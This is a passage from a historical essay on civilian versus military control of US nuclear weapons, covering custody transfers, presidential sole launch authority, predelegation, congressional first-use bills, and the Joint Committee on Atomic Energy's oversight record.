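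The April 1951 transfer was different because it involved complete weapons. When Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, found out that the Joint Chiefs had asked Truman for a small number of them, he telephoned the White House. Truman had already decided by the time he met Dean on 6 April. Nine bombs went to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, who had custody of them as Truman's personal representative. They reached Guam in late June.

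Dean called this the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility over a portion of our war reserve". But the Commission had not been consistent about custody. Only a month before, according to Wainstein and colleagues, its chairman had told the Military Liaison Committee that Commission custody was an empty concept because the military already did so much of the work. (The Pentagon history attributes the remark only to "at least one member".) That same April, the Commission and the Liaison Committee jointly proposed giving the forces enough capsules to match the casings they held. The Joint Chiefs rejected the offer as untimely, without explaining why. Dean may have objected more to being the last to learn of the transfer than to losing the nine bombs.

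### The agreed concepts of 1952 and Eisenhower's transfers

The Joint Chiefs reopened the question in December 1951, complaining that divided responsibility was bad for the country. Truman sent it to a committee of the National Security Council, and on 10 September 1952 he approved the resulting "Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons". Under these, the Defense Department would have custody of all weapons outside the continental United States and of as many inside it as might be needed "to assure operational flexibility and military readiness", while the Commission would keep the rest.

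Under a separate clause, using the weapons would require the president to authorise the secretary of defense, under whatever conditions the president specified. The Commission had objected to a vaguer draft of this clause. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018) point out that the final wording made it explicit that having a weapon did not give the forces permission to use it. The Commission did less well on custody. The agreement set no limit on the number of weapons in military hands, which would depend on what readiness required, and the military was the main judge of that.

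Eisenhower made broad use of the agreement. On 20 June 1953 he approved sending capsules abroad for the casings already there, at first only to Guam and to aircraft carriers, where no foreign government had a say. Britain, French Morocco and West Germany followed in 1954. That December he also approved storing weapons at operational bases in the United States.

In August 1955 Eisenhower ruled that the largest bombs, those with yields above 600 kilotons, or roughly forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, would remain in the Commission's custody even at military bases. The Commission therefore posted civilian custodians to the bases. They kept the capsules in their own locked structures, and nobody could insert one without a custodian's approval and presence. The Defense Department soon complained that a bomber that left its base in an alert without a capsule in its bomb would have to return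 for one before it could attack. It also complained that a civilian's presence aboard an ammunition ship might reveal to a spy what the ship was carrying.

### Automatic transfer in an emergency

The weapons the Commission still held were useful in a war only if it could release them quickly. In 1953 it estimated that an order would reach the storage sites twelve minutes after the president acted. Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that the estimate assumed ideal conditions, and a practice alert in June 1955 did produce serious delays.

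Eisenhower's remedy was to take himself out of the procedure. The Atomic Energy Commission and Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons* (1956), signed on 4 May, worked in this way:

- A "Defense Emergency" existed if a commander confirmed an attack on the United States, or a major attack by the communist powers on American forces overseas or on allied forces anywhere. An air-defence alert also counted.
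- Seven senior commanders could declare one, and each held a secret code word. The head of continental air defence could trigger the transfer without a code word, by declaring an alert.
- The local commander at each storage site then gave the Commission's custodian a signed certificate.
- The custodian had to release every finished weapon immediately. The president and the Commission's chairman learned of the transfer through a report afterwards.

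A warning of approaching aircraft could thus put the whole finished stockpile in military hands before the president knew. It did not authorise anyone to use the weapons, which Eisenhower dealt with in separate orders on predelegation. In 1961 the Commission produced a summary of the dispute, which Belk passed to President Kennedy's national security adviser (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy*). The summary describes the spring 1956 decision as the end of "any concerted effort" by the Commission to invoke civilian control.

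In February 1959 Eisenhower transferred all the weapons at dispersed sites, including the largest. The Commission then had only a reserve that the Joint Chiefs controlled. A revised agreement in 1960 ended automatic transfer and required an order from the Joint Chiefs or someone above them. By then the Commission had little to transfer, since Eisenhower's directives for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left it with less than 10 percent of the stockpile.

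Censors cut most of the numbers from the Pentagon history, but Wellerstein and Kelly note that some of the missing figures appear in the study by Wainstein and colleagues. These figures give the number of weapons at the end of each fiscal year, on 30 June.

| Year | Held by the Commission | Held by the armed forces | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
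| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The Commission held more than three times as many weapons in 1959 as in 1953, but its share fell below half because the stockpile grew tenfold and most of the additional weapons went to the military. Between 1957 and 1959, the number held by the military rose by about 6,100 and the number held by the Commission rose by about 400.

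### Why the civilian hold gave way

Civilian custody ended without any president deciding to abandon it. *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) attributes the change to many small decisions with three connected causes: a more dangerous strategic situation, a Commission that cared less about the issue after Lilienthal left, and new weapon designs.

The strategic cause seems to me the strongest.

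Wainstein and colleagues observe that Kyes made the same arguments for military custody in 1953 that Forrestal had made in 1948. But the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in August 1949, and by 1953 it had both a stockpile and the aircraft to deliver it. A procedure that took hours was now much less tolerable than when only the United States had the bomb, because a surprise attack might destroy American bombers on the ground.

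Civilian custody first broke down overseas, because of the Korean War and the military's reliance on foreign bases. The bombers of 1950 could not reach most Soviet targets without bases abroad, so keeping weapons ready for use meant moving them to places where Lilienthal had already admitted the Commission could not keep custody.

Weapon design explains the later transfers better than the early ones. Newer bombs had the nuclear part sealed permanently inside, so civilians could no longer hold it back as a separate capsule. But the bombs transferred from 1950 to 1953 had removable capsules, so sealed designs cannot have started the shift to military custody. Wellerstein argues that the sealed weapon was partly a result of that shift, since designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the priority.

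### Assertive and delegative control

The political scientist Peter Feaver built a general theory on this history. His *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) distinguishes two ways for civilians to control nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, they keep the means of use out of military hands, so an officer could not use a weapon without orders. Under delegative control, officers have the means and civilians rely on them to obey. Each has a drawback, because measures to ensure that weapons always work when the president wants them can weaken the assurance that nobody will ever use them otherwise, and vice versa (Feaver, 2017). Spreading weapons among lower commanders, for example, makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed but unauthorised use more likely.

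The chapter titles of *Guarding the guardians* date assertive control to 1945–49, a breach in it to 1950–52, delegative control to 1953–58, and a return of assertive control to 1959–62. The first period fits the events well, since Truman's remark about the lieutenant-colonel expresses the assertive position. The breach was narrower than its dates suggest, because the forces had no capsules, except in exercises, until they received the nine bombs of 1951, and the casings in Britain were useless without capsules. The agreed concepts of 1952 come close to defining delegative control in writing, because they gave the forces weapons but reserved the decision to use them to the president.

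The last date, 1959, is also the year Eisenhower gave the armed forces every dispersed weapon, so it makes sense only if assertive control does not require civilian custody. Electronic locks, which leave a weapon unusable without a code, later made assertive control possible without such custody. Civilian custody was therefore one method of assertive control, and a president could give it up and still look for another.

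### Was Commission custody ever a real barrier?

In May 1948 the Military Liaison Committee defined custody as accounting for the weapons, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and scientific study. By 1950 soldiers did the guarding, the routine inspection and much of the repair, under the Commission's supervision. At one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, the Commission had 11 employees and the military had about 500 people, including two assembly teams of 77 and about 200 guards. The Commission did not have enough staff to run its sites alone and had no plans to hire more. From February 1957 it also used military officers to hold the largest weapons at dispersed bases on its behalf.

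Eleven civilians could not have stopped 500 soldiers from taking the bombs. Civilian custody could still deter a seizure, because officers who took a weapon without a presidential order would have been committing an obvious crime under the 1946 Act, in front of witnesses outside their chain of command. It also added some delay. In 1948 and 1949, the one bomber group able to carry atomic weapons would have needed five or six days to collect its bombs from a Commission site and fly them to a forward base, though much of that delay came from distance and assembly, which would have slowed the Air Force whoever had custody.

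The most damaging evidence comes from General Curtis LeMay, who took over the Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, in 1948. In a group interview that Kohn and Harahan (1988) published as *Strategic Air Warfare*, LeMay recalled worrying that his troops guarded the bombs while a Commission employee had the key, and said he sent someone to talk to the man. If Washington had disappeared one morning, LeMay said, "I was going to take the bombs", and the two sides "had an understanding" about it. When a fellow general pressed him, he said that under some circumstances he would also have used them without orders.

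LeMay was an old man recalling events from some decades earlier, and he could not remember the employee's name or the exact date. He was describing a case in which no president could be reached, and he never acted on the arrangement. But the Commission's custody depended on its employee refusing to hand over a bomb without the president's order, and by LeMay's account that employee had agreed in advance to an exception the president had not approved.

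## Who could order the bombs to be used?

*The President and the Bomb* explains that presidents themselves built up their authority to order a nuclear strike, through orders and directives that Congress never voted on. People often cite the 1946 Act as the legal basis for this authority, but the Act covers the manufacture and delivery of weapons, not their use.

### The third bomb

Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Groves wrote it, and Stimson, the secretary of war, approved it on 25 July 1945. Truman agreed orally but signed nothing, and he may not have understood that two bombs would fall within days of each other. Groves later called Truman's decision "one of noninterference". Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain each needed the other's consent to use the bomb against anyone else.

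On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves told General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, that he could have another bomb ready to drop in about a week. Marshall replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people "too horrible" and did not like killing "all those kids".

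Presidential control therefore began as a restraint, when Truman took the decision away from officers who were preparing to use the bomb again. But his order covered only the war with Japan, and nobody had settled who would decide in the next war.

### NSC-30

In early 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who was planning the force that became the Strategic Air Command, wrote that the orders would come from a very high level, "probably" the president. The armed forces still had no clearer answer in May 1948, when Kenneth Royall, by then secretary of the Army, asked for a formal study. Royall wrote that the Joint Chiefs might order the use of atomic weapons on their own initiative, or that the president or some other official might have to decide. He mainly wanted a clear answer, so that nobody would lose time after a sudden attack. The State Department commented that the question had never officially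 come before it.

In September 1948, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, usually called NSC-30, gave the decision to use the bombs to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required".

Most of NSC-30 is about whether the United States should commit itself in advance to using or not using the bomb. It recommended doing neither. It argued that nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war, and that the military would plan to use the bomb in any case. It also warned that any official discussion would reach the Soviet Union and raise doubts about American resolve, which might provoke an attack, and that it would alarm Western Europeans who relied on the bomb for protection. It opposed public debate as well, and said that if the American people were to decide the moral question at all, they should do so in an actual emergency.

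NSC-30 settled that the president would decide whether to use atomic bombs but set no conditions on the decision. He did not have to consult anyone, and the paper does not mention Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war. The drafters wanted political as well as military judgement in the choice of targets, but they did not work out how to combine them. The lack of conditions also left Truman free to refuse to use the bombs, and the armed forces knew it. Wainstein and colleagues note that, despite the official emphasis on deterrence, there was no assurance in these years that the president would authorise the use of atomic weapons.

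### Korea and the appeal to law

Truman caused alarm at a press conference on 30 November 1950, soon after China intervened in the Korean War. He said that the use of the bomb had always been under active consideration and that the commander in the field would have charge of the weapons. That sounded as if General Douglas MacArthur might decide whether to use them. The White House quickly clarified that the law reserved this decision for the president, and that he had not yet approved any use of the bomb. If the president did authorise the use of a weapon, the field commander would control only its tactical delivery.

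The White House described the practice correctly, but it was wrong about the law, because no statute covered who could order the bombs to be used. Its staff were presumably reading too much into the delivery clause of the 1946 Act, which gave the president control of use only while the Commission held every bomb. The agreed concepts of 1952 had a separate clause on use and appear to be the first document to set out a chain of command for it. Under that chain, the secretary of defense would pass on the president's order but could not veto it.

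Britain had also lost its veto by then. The Quebec Agreement had given it the only formal veto that anyone had ever held over an American president's use of the bomb, but the two governments cancelled the agreement in January 1948. When Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, came to Washington in December 1950, Truman said only that he wished to keep him informed of developments that might lead to the bomb's use.

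### Permission in advance

Eisenhower was more willing than Truman to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary ones. According to the Commission's summary that Belk sent to the Kennedy White House, his policy was to consider nuclear weapons as available in a war as other munitions, and not to rule them out even in a local conflict.

If only the president could order a nuclear attack, a surprise attack on Washington might leave no one to give the order. Eisenhower therefore gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, a practice called predelegation. He began with air defence in 1956. In May 1957 he approved a broader "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons", which applied when an attack left no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* includes a draft from that February. Senior commanders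 received detailed instructions in 1959.

Predelegation did not formally breach presidential control, because the commanders would be acting on authority the president had given them. The President and the Bomb says it preserved that control "as a legal construct" while giving the military more autonomy. In practice, an officer would have to judge whether the attack was real and serious enough, and whether there was no time to reach the president. Truman had wanted to keep such decisions away from officers. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war in response to a large Soviet military move.

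Giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons was risky, but it addressed a weakness in Truman's requirement that the president approve any use. The more a weapon depends on one person's approval, the more an enemy gains by killing that person first. Eisenhower could have reduced this danger by improving communications and the line of succession, as his successors tried to do, but neither was reliable enough in the 1950s. Later presidents narrowed the advance permissions and looked for ways to make unauthorised use physically impossible. The public record is incomplete because some highly important documents on American nuclear policy are still classified, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records.

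### Sole authority today

The president can now order a nuclear attack from anywhere on Earth. Gibbons describes how an aide follows the president with a briefcase called the "football", while the president carries a card called the "biscuit" to prove his or her identity. Advisers may join the discussion, but the order is valid without their agreement.

The president does not need the secretary of defense's consent, though many people believe otherwise. The belief may come from the rule that two people must act together to launch a missile. That rule applies to the crews who carry out the order, who check that it is authentic but do not decide whether it is wise. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, the authority belonged to a committee, the Politburo, and some nuclear-armed states today require more than one person to take part in the decision.

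Defenders of sole authority now usually cite the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. "The President and the Bomb" points out that this argument appeared only after the practice was in place. Truman acted because he feared what others would do with the bomb.

Civilian control succeeded by the standard of 1946, because no general may lawfully decide alone to start a nuclear war. But the president may, and neither Congress, the cabinet, nor the courts have any required part in the decision. The scientists' petition of October 1945 had complained of officials who would answer to nobody, and civilian control left the president close to that position on the most important decision.

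### Is one person enough?

The main argument for sole authority is that there may be little time to decide. A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine near the coast would take less. By the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command was already putting growing numbers of its bombers on 15-minute alert. Congress could not debate a response that quickly. A single decision-maker also makes the chain of command clear, as Royall had wanted. Officers do not have to wonder whether a second official has agreed, and an enemy cannot hope that disagreement in Washington will prevent a response. The president is also elected, unlike the generals or the secretary of defense, so the public knows who is responsible.

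The argument about time supports letting one person respond to an attack that is already under way, but not letting one person start a nuclear war, because a country that strikes first can usually choose when to do so. Acting quickly is also dangerous. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers falsely display a massive Soviet attack, and a president who had ordered retaliation within minutes would have started a nuclear war. Accountability offers little protection, because voters and Congress can punish a president only after the bombs have fallen.

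Opponents worry most about a reckless order. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. Officers must refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2017 that they would, but he did not know what would happen next. Refusal is an uncertain safeguard because it depends on an officer deciding, in minutes and probably with little information, that the president's order is illegal.

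The war with Iran, which began with American strikes on 28 February 2026, has made this worry more concrete. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argue that President Donald Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that can lead to an unwise and indefensible use of nuclear weapons. Truman's arrangement has a structural problem whether or not this diagnosis, made from a distance, is correct. It restrained the use of the bomb because Truman was more reluctant to use it than the officers around him, so under a president who is more willing than his officers, it removes the restraint that their reluctance would provide.

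Congress might not always be more cautious than the president. In *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, written in September 1948, Allen (1948) thought that public opinion "might force the use of atomic weapons" on an unwilling president, because Americans would not accept casualties that a shorter war could have prevented. Members of Congress would feel the same pressure. This is an argument against letting Congress order a strike, but a much weaker one against requiring its consent to a first strike, since either Congress or the president could then stop it.

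### The bills to limit first use

The main proposal in Congress would require that second consent. Senator Edward Markey introduced the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) on 22 January 2025 with six co-sponsors, including Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders. Representative Ted Lieu sponsored the House version. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill's reasoning is that a nuclear first strike is a major act of war and only Congress can declare war, so a president should need its explicit authorisation. The bill would leave the president free to retaliate against a nuclear attack, so the argument about time is a weak objection to it.

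Markey and Lieu first proposed the limit while Barack Obama was still president, according to the Global Security Institute, a disarmament group. A stricter version would prohibit first use altogether, even if Congress approved it. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) called for such a law on 7 April, after Trump had threatened Iran that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Critics of either version can still use NSC-30's argument that any public limit would encourage enemies and unsettle allies. That argument is more persuasive against a complete ban than against a bill that would let Congress authorise a strike.

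Neither idea is close to becoming law. The Senate sent Markey's bill to the Foreign Relations Committee on the day he introduced it, and it has made no recorded progress since. Markey also drafted *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025), an amendment that would have added the same limit to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, but it was not adopted. In July 2026 the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, still listed the House and Senate bills as pending. Resistbot's petition *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, from the same summer, said that no Republican in either chamber had co-sponsored them. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

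Trump said of Iran in October, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to," according to Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026). He could still order a nuclear attack without anyone else's approval. Two weeks after his statement, more than 200 organisations asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026).

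Congress had already tried to stop the conventional war. In June the Senate approved a war powers resolution on Iran for the first time (AP, 2026). *Hold Fast* gives the votes as 215 to 208 in the House and 50 to 48 in the Senate (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026). The resolution did not have the force of law, and the fighting continued. A statute on first use would have that force, but the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

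## Did the Joint Committee of Congress check the executive?

The 1946 Act gave Congress no say in a nuclear strike, but for thirty years the Joint Committee helped decide how many bombs the country made and how the armed forces guarded them abroad. The committee often defied presidents and usually won. In most of these disputes, though, it wanted a larger programme than the executive did, which is not the kind of check that people who worry about the bomb usually have in mind.

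### What the committee could do

The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of each from one party. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) includes a short history of the committee that relies heavily on Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal. Their 1961 study called it probably the most powerful committee Congress had ever had.

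Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to the Joint Committee, which could report it to both chambers. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had that right. Normally each chamber's own committee writes a version of a bill, and if the two chambers pass different texts, a conference of members from both must reconcile them. The Joint Committee sent both chambers the same text, so they rarely disagreed. When they did, the Joint Committee's own members formed the conference. Only four of its annual bills authorising the Commission's work needed a conference.

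The law required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed." In 1954 Congress placed the same duty on the Defense Department and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy. The committee took "currently" to cover decisions that officials had not yet made, so it could object in time to change the outcome. It had about 20 staff members to do this work, while the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. It could also borrow the Commission's employees.

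Congress gradually added to these powers. From 1951 the Commission had to submit any proposed exchange of secret atomic data with another country to the committee and wait 30 days. Later laws imposed similar waits for some other decisions, including certain contracts for electricity. The committee gained control more slowly over authorisations, the laws that approve an agency's projects before Congress votes money for them. The 1946 Act had authorised the Commission's work permanently. In 1954 Congress began to require new authorisation for construction, and by 1963 for everything the Commission did.

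The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, though it already had most of its legal rights, so the law alone does not explain its influence. Its members' long service also helped. Few gave up their seats, because a seat did not count against their other committee assignments. Chet Holifield of California and Melvin Price of Illinois joined in 1946 and were still there in 1974, having served longer than any commissioner.

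### Pressing for more

When the committee became active, it mostly pushed for expansion. McMahon, its chairman, joined the campaign for the hydrogen bomb in late 1949, and in 1951 he urged the Senate to spend far more on atomic weapons. Green and Rosenthal describe the Commission in those years as willing but cautious, and the committee as urging it on.

Authorisation bills later gave the committee a more direct way to influence policy. According to Green and Rosenthal, from 1957 it used these bills to start projects that the executive opposed, and it did not accept the president's budget limits as a reason to drop them. The committee had wanted more plutonium for years. Congress authorised $3 million in 1957 to design another reactor for making weapons material, and $145 million in 1958 to build one at Hanford.

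The committee also backed Hyman Rickover, the naval officer in charge of nuclear propulsion. One scholar of the period credits the committee with saving the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, from hostile admirals. This was civilian control in that elected civilians overruled the Navy's leaders, but they did so on behalf of another officer. Rickover's influence over the committee disturbed Stuart Symington, a Missouri senator who joined it in 1971.

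McMahon told the Senate in 1946 that it needed a means of "watching over" the Commission. Congress is entitled to want more weapons than the president does, but an overseer who urges an agency to build faster is poorly placed to notice if production is moving too quickly.

The committee fought hardest over information. Lewis Strauss, who became the Commission's chairman in 1953, was also Eisenhower's personal adviser on atomic energy. He withheld some matters from the committee, arguing that his advice to the president was confidential. Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who became the committee's chairman in 1955, fought him for years. In 1958 Strauss declined another term. The committee then won a Commission chairman who agreed with it, although it was supposed to watch him. It agreed to confirm John McCone only after he had assured it that he shared its view of how to run the Commission,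 and he later supported the committee's programmes even when they conflicted with the president's budget.

### American warheads on allied missiles

The committee did its most useful oversight in Europe. In 1958 Congress amended the law to allow closer nuclear cooperation with allies. Defense officials had testified that American forces would keep custody of the warheads, separate from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them, and committee members repeated this assurance to their colleagues. By 1959, however, Thor missiles operated by the Royal Air Force in Britain carried American warheads. Launching one took two keys, one held by an American and the other by a British officer. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) later wrote that American custody then "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

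The Defense Department did not officially tell the committee about the two-key system until the committee asked. James Ramey, then the committee's staff director, complained about this in 1960 in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. He objected that the department reported only what it considered significant, and only after making its decisions. It also classified the two-key system as secret while newspapers were publishing photographs of it, so members of Congress who obeyed the secrecy rules could not properly discuss something that anyone could read about.

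In January 1960 the State Department defended a plan to put American nuclear rockets on British fighter aircraft in peacetime, under a secret agreement. The committee objected so strongly that the administration set the plan aside. That November and December five members, led by Holifield, inspected 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. According to a State Department appraisal published by the National Security Archive, the members found "what many of them hoped to find", namely examples of loose American control.

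The committee's members complained that Allied aircraft were on the runway with American bombs already aboard, and that one base relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. They thought American custody of the weapons now existed only in name, and they worried about sabotage or a coup in countries with unstable governments. They wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit. They also opposed the planned Jupiter missile sites in Turkey, but the American government built them anyway.

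### Coded locks

Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee, proposed a technical remedy in which each weapon would have an electronic device and Americans would hold the master control. In the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), the transcript of a secret meeting, Holifield says that a member of the Commission had been on the tour and that the weapons laboratories started work soon after the group returned.

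The result was the permissive action link. In outline, it works like this:

- A lock built into the weapon blocks a step needed to arm it, for example by keeping a circuit open.
- The lock releases only when someone enters the right code.
- The people who guard or carry the weapon do not have the code. A higher headquarters keeps it and sends it when it permits use.
- Later versions also disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

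With the permissive action link, a thief or an allied officer acting alone could still carry the bomb away but could not readily explode it. The removable capsule had provided the same protection in the early bombs.

In April 1962 Kennedy ordered the Commission to produce the links for weapons assigned to allied forces. In June the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) extended the order to all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces. In October Kennedy required the Defense Department to get his approval in principle before it offered any ally secret atomic data, delivery vehicles or weapons. The Pentagon's history traces the April and October orders to the committee's disclosures.

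In September Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the government had gone further with the June order than the committee's members had expected. He said they saw no need for locks on weapons wholly in American hands, such as those aboard American ships, because locks might cause delay. Lemnitzer agreed, and warned that if an attack cut communications, American troops could be left with bombs that did not work.

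His concern about communications was reasonable. But the committee was mainly guarding against foreigners, even though an American, LeMay, had been ready to take bombs without orders. The committee deserves credit for starting work on the locks, and Kennedy for applying them to American forces against the committee's advice.

Holifield made a more serious admission at the same meeting. "The bulk of Congress is under the misapprehension", he said, that officials were obeying the law on possession of the weapons, when they were evading it. He said this in private, and he assured General Lemnitzer that the committee had issued no press release about its findings. The committee had good reasons to be discreet, since publicity could have embarrassed allies and shown an enemy which bases were weak. It had wanted the Eisenhower administration to propose a change in the law, but the administration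 had refused because a change would limit its freedom of action. The committee had the power to report its own bill, but in September 1962 Holifield was still suggesting that someone should consider changing the law.

### Borden's letter

The committee's access to secrets also had an unplanned consequence. It let William Borden, a lawyer and former bomber pilot who directed the committee's staff from 1949 to 1953, study the government's security file on J. Robert Oppenheimer. Borden worked closely with McMahon to promote the hydrogen bomb, and he came to distrust Oppenheimer, who had advised against building it.

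On 7 November 1953, some months after leaving the Joint Committee's staff, Borden wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that "more probably than not" Oppenheimer was a Soviet agent. Most of the evidence he cited was already in Oppenheimer's file. Hoover sent the letter to the White House, Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and the Commission held its security hearing in 1954.

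Borden wrote as a private citizen, without a request from the committee, and nobody ever proved his charge. But he could hardly have assembled it without the access he had through the committee, which Congress had created to oversee the Commission. Oversight of a secret programme gives a few unelected staff members a great deal of sensitive information about individuals, and the 1946 Act did little to control how they used it.

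### Partner and promoter

Green and Rosenthal mainly criticized the committee for no longer overseeing the executive. It influenced policy mostly by joining in the executive's decisions before officials settled them, and only occasionally by passing laws. This made it effective, but legislators who helped make a decision have little reason to investigate it. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member from California, complained in 1960 that there was "only a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policies the committee decided and which the Commission did. In 1962 Ramey left the committee's staff to become a commissioner.

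The Joint Committee also left the rest of Congress with little part in decisions on atomic energy. It gave members a single proposal, where two committees might have given them competing ones. Few members knew enough about the subject to question the proposal, and they could not see the secret information behind it. When the committee was united, Congress almost always followed it, even when the president strongly objected.

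Senator Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years and also sat on Foreign Relations, but he learned how many atomic weapons the country had only after he joined the Joint Committee. The military had refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept atomic weapons overseas. He had been the first secretary of the Air Force, so it is unlikely that anyone doubted he could keep a secret.

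In the committee's defence, a small group that knew the facts was better than none. During the war the leaders of a few congressional committees had hidden the Manhattan Project's money in other budgets, and almost nobody else in Congress knew what it was for. The Joint Committee could also inform the public when it chose to. In March 1959 Anderson released a Defense Department finding that radioactive fallout from weapons tests was coming down from the stratosphere much faster than the Commission had predicted. Ramey writes that the department had tried to keep the report classified, although the committee had already persuaded officials that it need not be secret.

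By 1974 even the committee accepted that Congress needed more information. That July Symington introduced a bill that would have required the committee's senators to report to the Senate twice in each session on nuclear weapons and policy. Price, the committee's chairman, proposed a bill extending the reports to both chambers. The committee unanimously approved a replacement for both bills that required one report a year to each chamber, unclassified as far as possible.

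The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), the file sent to President Gerald Ford with the bill, states that many members of Congress "feel inadequately informed" about nuclear matters. The Atomic Energy Commission saw no great need for the bill and wrote that hearings and documents already served its purpose. The Joint Committee also listed its many publications, but conceded that a regular summary "has merit". Ford signed the bill in December.

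The bill is good evidence for the critics, because the 1946 Act already required the committee's members to report to their chambers "from time to time", yet twenty-eight years later Congress had to set them a deadline. The bill does not show that the committee deliberately misled anyone, and much of what it published on civilian nuclear power was detailed. Members of Congress had more trouble finding out about nuclear weapons.

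### Why Congress abolished it

A shared commitment to nuclear energy had held the committee together, but that commitment weakened in the early 1970s. Members of Congress, including some on the committee, began to worry about the safety of nuclear power stations. Critics also objected that the Commission both promoted the industry and regulated it. In 1973 Dixie Lee Ray, the Commission's new chairman, reorganised its staff without the committee's consent. Her predecessors would not have dared to do this, but the committee was now too divided to stop her.

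In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and split its work between two new agencies. The House gave another committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy, which ended the Joint Committee's monopoly on oversight. Two years later the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other critics thought it had done too little about the spread of nuclear technology to more countries.

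House Democrats stripped the Joint Committee of its powers in January 1977, and Congress abolished it on 5 August. *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (Kaiser 2008) adds less dramatic causes: the Senate was consolidating its committees at the time, other committees wanted a share of energy policy, and six of the Joint Committee's 18 seats were empty. The vacancies suggest that a seat was no longer worth much, because members of other committees could by then get information about atomic energy and write bills on it.

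### The proposal to copy it for intelligence

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and proposed two remedies. Congress could create a joint intelligence committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Alternatively, each chamber could keep its own committee but give it power over both authorisations and appropriations, so that the people who supervised the agencies would also control their money.

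The atomic committee was an obvious model because it had kept secrets well, its members had usually worked across party lines, and agencies had taken it seriously. Kaiser reports the argument that officials would be franker with one small group than with two larger ones, and that Congress would know whom to blame if oversight failed. The chief objection, which came from the same history, was that if a single committee grew too close to the agencies it supervised, there would be no second committee to notice. Two committees also bring different constituencies and election schedules to the same question.

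Congress adopted neither remedy. In October 2004 the Senate loosened term limits on its intelligence committee and cut its membership from 17 to 15, but it left spending with the Appropriations Committee. In 2007 the House created a panel of ten appropriators and three members of its intelligence committee, but the panel could only make recommendations on the intelligence budget. Congress probably rejected the remedies largely because members wanted to protect their committees' existing powers. A joint committee would have replaced both intelligence committees, and the alternative would have taken control of intelligence spending from the appropriators.

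Intelligence was also harder to leave to a few specialists. Most members had been content to leave atomic energy to the Joint Committee, but many knew about intelligence and almost all had strong views on terrorism. Congress could not have copied the whole design either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not cancel executive decisions by a resolution that never went to the president. Some of the Joint Committee's waiting periods had relied on the threat of such a resolution. The Joint Committee had also never worked while different parties controlled the House and the Senate.

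Congress had already copied the 1946 Act's most famous provision into the rules for both intelligence committees, written in the 1970s, which entitle them to be "fully and currently informed". The 9/11 Commission still found their oversight dysfunctional. The Congressional Research Service quotes one scholar's explanation that the atomic committee did better with those words because the executive was unable or unwilling to resist the committee for most of its life.

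## Did civilian commissioners act differently from the military?

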